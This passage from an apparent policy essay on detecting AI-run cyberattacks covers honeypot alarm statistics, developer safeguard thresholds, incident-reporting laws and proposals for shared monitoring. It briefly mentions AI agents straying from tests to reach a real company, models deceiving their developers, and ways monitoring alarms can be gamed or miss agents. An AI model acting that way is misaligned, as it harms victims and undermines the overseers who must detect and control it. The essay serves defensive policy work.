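Most field signals are useful only for this last purpose, because they don't identify a model. Miessler's database lists a model for fewer than half of its attacks, and a scan that finds an Artex console doesn't show which model it uses. Fingerprinting can help, but it works best when the agent truthfully gives its own name. Even an investigator with complete logs may find that an attacker used three companies' models for different steps, and that no single model could have completed the attack alone.

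A more basic problem is that thresholds apply to individual models, but the ability to break into a network also depends on the harness, budget and human help. Booz Allen's test of Claude Sonnet showed how much a harness can add. A better free harness can therefore make many older models more dangerous even if no developer releases a new one. OpenAI recognises part of this problem and treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

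Developers could practically respond to the anonymous signal with a laboratory test. When scans or investigations show that a framework is spreading, each developer could run its current models in that framework against a standard practice network. If a model does much better than in its original test, the developer has evidence about a named model and can apply its threshold. Testing every model with every minor tool would be wasteful, so the trigger could be a certain number of exposed installations or a few confirmed break-ins. Weekly counts of Artex consoles could have triggered such a test in September 2026.

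Developers can do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because they can't suspend an account or add a safeguard to a copy on someone else's computer. For those models, the useful response to a field signal comes from governments, software makers and possible victims, who don't need to know which model crossed which threshold.

Evidence about other developers' models can even lead a developer to weaken its own safeguards. If attackers mostly use cheap models with little protection, a developer can argue that its own model adds little to the danger. Google may take into account that similar models are available with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain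 more protective than the other company. At Anthropic, the board and an independent trust must approve a risk report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on this kind of argument.

The argument is sometimes right, but the field data behind it can be misleading. Attackers with Artex chose Chinese models partly because the models lacked visible safeguards. That doesn't show that a stronger American model would add little danger if it were equally easy to misuse, since attackers might switch to it as soon as its developer relaxed the safeguards.

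### Setting an alarm

A monitor who waits to see the numbers before deciding what counts as alarming will be tempted to explain them away. It's better to choose a rule in advance. Suppose a fleet of honeypots normally detects two AI agents a month, and its owner raises an alarm in any month with six or more. If the detections are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of an alarm in a given month is

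P(alarm) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed over k = 0 to 5

where λ is the average number of detections per month. At the normal rate of two, the chance is 1.7%, so a false alarm occurs about once in 60 months. If the true rate triples to six, the chance rises to 55%, and the alarm takes 1.8 months on average. If the rate only doubles, it takes nearly five months. The table compares this rule with other cut-offs.

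| Alarm at | Months between false alarms | Average months to detect a doubling | Average months to detect a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 or more | 19 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 or more | 60 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 7 or more | 221 | 9.0 | 2.5 |

These figures depend heavily on the detections being independent. If each operator sets off two detections, the normal rate is one operator a month, and three operators are enough for an alarm. The chance of three or more in a month is 8%, so a false alarm comes about once a year instead of once in five years.

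No cut-off is right for every purpose, because the best one depends on what mistakes cost. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, and *L* the avoidable harm from each month that a real rise goes unnoticed. If the rate triples after an average of 36 normal months, the expected cost of a rule over that period is about

36 × *p*₀ × *F* + *L* / *p*₁

Here *p*₀ is the monthly chance of an alarm at the normal rate, and *p*₁ is the chance after the rate has tripled. The first term is the loss from false alarms, and the second is the loss from delay. A cut-off of six minimises the total loss if a month's delay is between about 0.6 and 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, five is better, and above about 15 times, four is better still. Below that range, the owner should wait for at least seven.

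One fleet can therefore use several cut-offs. At four detections, the owner might ask an analyst to read the sessions and call two or three firms that investigate break-ins. False alarms would trigger this work about every seven months, which is a small burden. At six, a government agency might tell organisations to install overdue fixes within days. Stopping a training run is far more disruptive, and a honeypot alarm is poor evidence about any particular model, so a developer should want other evidence first.

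An alarm is also stronger evidence than a month without one. With the cut-off at six, an alarm is 33 times as likely when the rate has tripled as when it is normal. If the owner thought there was a 10% chance that the rate had tripled, an alarm would raise that chance to 79%, and a month without one would lower it to about 5%. Three months without an alarm would lower it to 1%, but they would lower a 10% chance of a doubling only to about 5%.

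This assumes regular tests with known agents show that the honeypots' sensitivity is stable. If sensitivity falls as attacks rise, the rule may never trigger. A rise in detections can also be misleading, but an analyst can examine the extra sessions to find the cause, whereas there are no records of the agents that the fleet missed.

This is why detecting AI attacks in honeypots may justify tighter safeguards, but a lack of detections should not justify relaxing them. Wrongly tightening safeguards is also easier to undo than wrongly relaxing them. A developer can drop extra identity checks that prove unnecessary, but it can't recall an open-weight model that it released because honeypots had detected no AI attacks.

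Followed strictly, this rule would only tighten safeguards, and false alarms would gradually make AI tools useless for honest security work. OpenAI already expects Astra's protections to slow or block some legitimate tasks. The answer is to relax safeguards when there is positive evidence that it's safe, for example when most organisations have fixed the flaw attackers were using, or when tests show that a narrower restriction stops the same attacks. Each emergency measure could also have a deadline for deciding whether to keep it.

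### What the reporting laws cover

Some laws require AI developers to report incidents, and others require victims of cyberattacks to report them. The table lists the main reporting duties as lawmakers adopted them. The detailed deadlines for the EU's AI Act come from a voluntary code of practice.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" in the Act. In the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
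| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours, with the law due to apply from January 2027 |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Covered operators in 16 sectors, to the cybersecurity agency CISA | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents and 24 hours for payments |
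| EU's NIS2 directive | Essential and important organisations, to a national authority or response team | Significant incidents | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice and one month after that for a final report |

The American reporting rule for victims has taken much longer than planned. Congress passed the underlying act in 2022, but the duty to report begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported in July that a lapse in funding for CISA's parent department had delayed meetings about the rule. In September, Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) still advised companies to prepare for publication, possibly that month.

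The three AI laws cover incidents linked to the developer's own model, so any report filed under them shows that AI was involved. But their definitions exclude many of the attacks discussed here. California's law mainly covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI, explaining how it complies, describes severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The harm done by the French-speaking hacktivist who broke into at least 14 organisations would probably fall far below that level. The European code is broader, because a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if no one is hurt.

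The code's five-day limit also starts only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In the Medicare case, such a limit would have shortened only the time OpenAI took to tell the Australian government, not the longer time it took to discover the breach. Since these laws require developers to report to regulators, the victim would still have depended on a regulator or the developer to tell it about the breach.

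CIRCIA and NIS2 have the opposite gap. They cover serious attacks regardless of the tools used, but neither requires victims to report whether AI was involved. CIRCIA requires a description of the attacker's techniques, and NIS2's final report must give the type of threat or the likely root cause. A victim could mention AI under either requirement, but one that never looked for it could leave it out and still comply.

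Attacks with open-weight models tend to go unrecorded as AI attacks because the developer doesn't know about them and the victim has no duty to find out whether an AI agent carried them out. Much of the Artex activity of autumn 2026 fits this description. A regulator could receive hundreds of reports from victims and still be unable to tell whether AI-run attacks were rising.

It would help to add a question to the victims' form on whether evidence of AI use was strong, weak or absent, or whether nobody had looked. That last answer is essential, because otherwise an agency would count every unexamined case as an attack without AI. The question belongs in the final report rather than the first notice, since victims rarely know the answer within 72 hours. The agency should also publish how many victims chose each answer, because more victims will look for AI use as a tool becomes better known.

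### Proposals for better shared evidence

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require security measures from AI developers, the services that host models, the businesses that build on them, and users. Including hosts matters for monitoring because many people who use open-weight models rent time on a hosting service instead of running the model themselves. The host could detect some attacks that the developer never sees, but not those that use models running on attackers' own machines. OpenAI also has an interest in spreading the responsibility, because it has had to explain several incidents involving its own agents.

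Confidential reporting has worked in aviation for half a century. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally won't use these reports to punish people, and those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a penalty. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

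The system would suit AI developers whose agents stray from tests. Their staff know things that no outsider could reconstruct, and lawsuits such as California's give the developers a reason to say less. A near miss, such as an agent that tried to reach a real company and failed, would be an ideal subject. The system would be less suitable for criminal attacks, because the criminals know the most about those.

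Confidential reports also can't replace a count, because people choose whether to send them, and a rise may mean only that more people trust the system. They are useful for showing how incidents happen. Protection from liability also needs limits, or a developer could report a serious breach to escape responsibility for it. A sensible compromise would keep the report out of court but let victims sue using other evidence.

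Shared sensors would improve measurement more. Cloud companies, universities and national agencies could run the same set of decoys in different networks, apply the same test for agents and publish monthly totals of sessions, distinct operators and detections. Combining the fleets would also reveal trends sooner. With an average of two detections a month, a doubling takes almost five months to trigger the alarm set at six. With 20 a month, an alarm set at 30 would almost always detect a doubling in the first month, with a similar or lower rate of false alarms.

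The main objection is that attackers could learn to recognise a standard decoy. Operators could vary the decoys' appearance while keeping the test the same, and publish totals without addresses. A subtler problem is that anyone could set off the alarm on purpose. An attacker, or a company that sells protection against AI attacks, could send a few dozen harmless agents to the decoys. If an alarm automatically led to restrictions on AI models, a competitor might do the same. Someone should therefore check a sample of the sessions before anyone takes major action on an alarm. Privacy is a smaller concern than with company logs because decoys have no legitimate users, though they may record data that attackers stole elsewhere.

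A common scale of autonomy would make reports easier to compare. *Cybersecurity AI* already offers six levels, and Miessler's database uses three. But most investigators lack the evidence to tell how often a person intervened. A compulsory level would encourage publishers to guess in their own favour, with a security firm preferring "autonomous" and an AI developer preferring "assisted". Reports should therefore allow "unknown" as an answer and grade the evidence separately from the level.

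Outsiders with access to company logs could answer questions that can't be answered any other way, such as how many flagged accounts belonged to honest testers. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research set a precedent when they spent six days at OpenAI, but they were studying OpenAI's own agents rather than customers. Anthropic plans to let independent reviewers read its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish comments, and it bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. It could also ask those reviewers to check its misuse figures. The policy currently requires a full review only for the most capable models, and only if the public version of the report leaves out important information.

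Log access also has a statistical limit. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen accounts that the company never flagged and finds no attackers. By the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of unflagged accounts could still belong to attackers, or about 30,000 if the company has 10 million of them. The auditor would do better to focus on accounts that look somewhat suspicious, such as new ones that run security tools at night, and to plant a few test attackers to see whether the company catches them.

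Customers have good reason to object, because logs contain medical questions, business plans and the work of honest security testers. Auditors could work on the company's premises, see only the sampled sessions and take away only totals. This would protect privacy but make the audit harder to repeat. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system for watching its own models adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. A small hosting company might not be able to afford that, so a law could start with the largest services or require cheaper checks from the rest.

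A law that relies on developers' own reports can discourage them from looking for attackers. If it imposed costly restrictions on any developer that reported more than ten hacking cases a quarter, the easiest way to avoid them would be to employ fewer investigators. The developer with the best detectors would look the most dangerous, while attackers would be safest with whichever developer made the least effort to find them. Regulators can reduce this problem by judging developers partly on how many planted test attackers they catch, and by basing alarms on signals that developers don't control, such as shared honeypots, scans and victims' reports.
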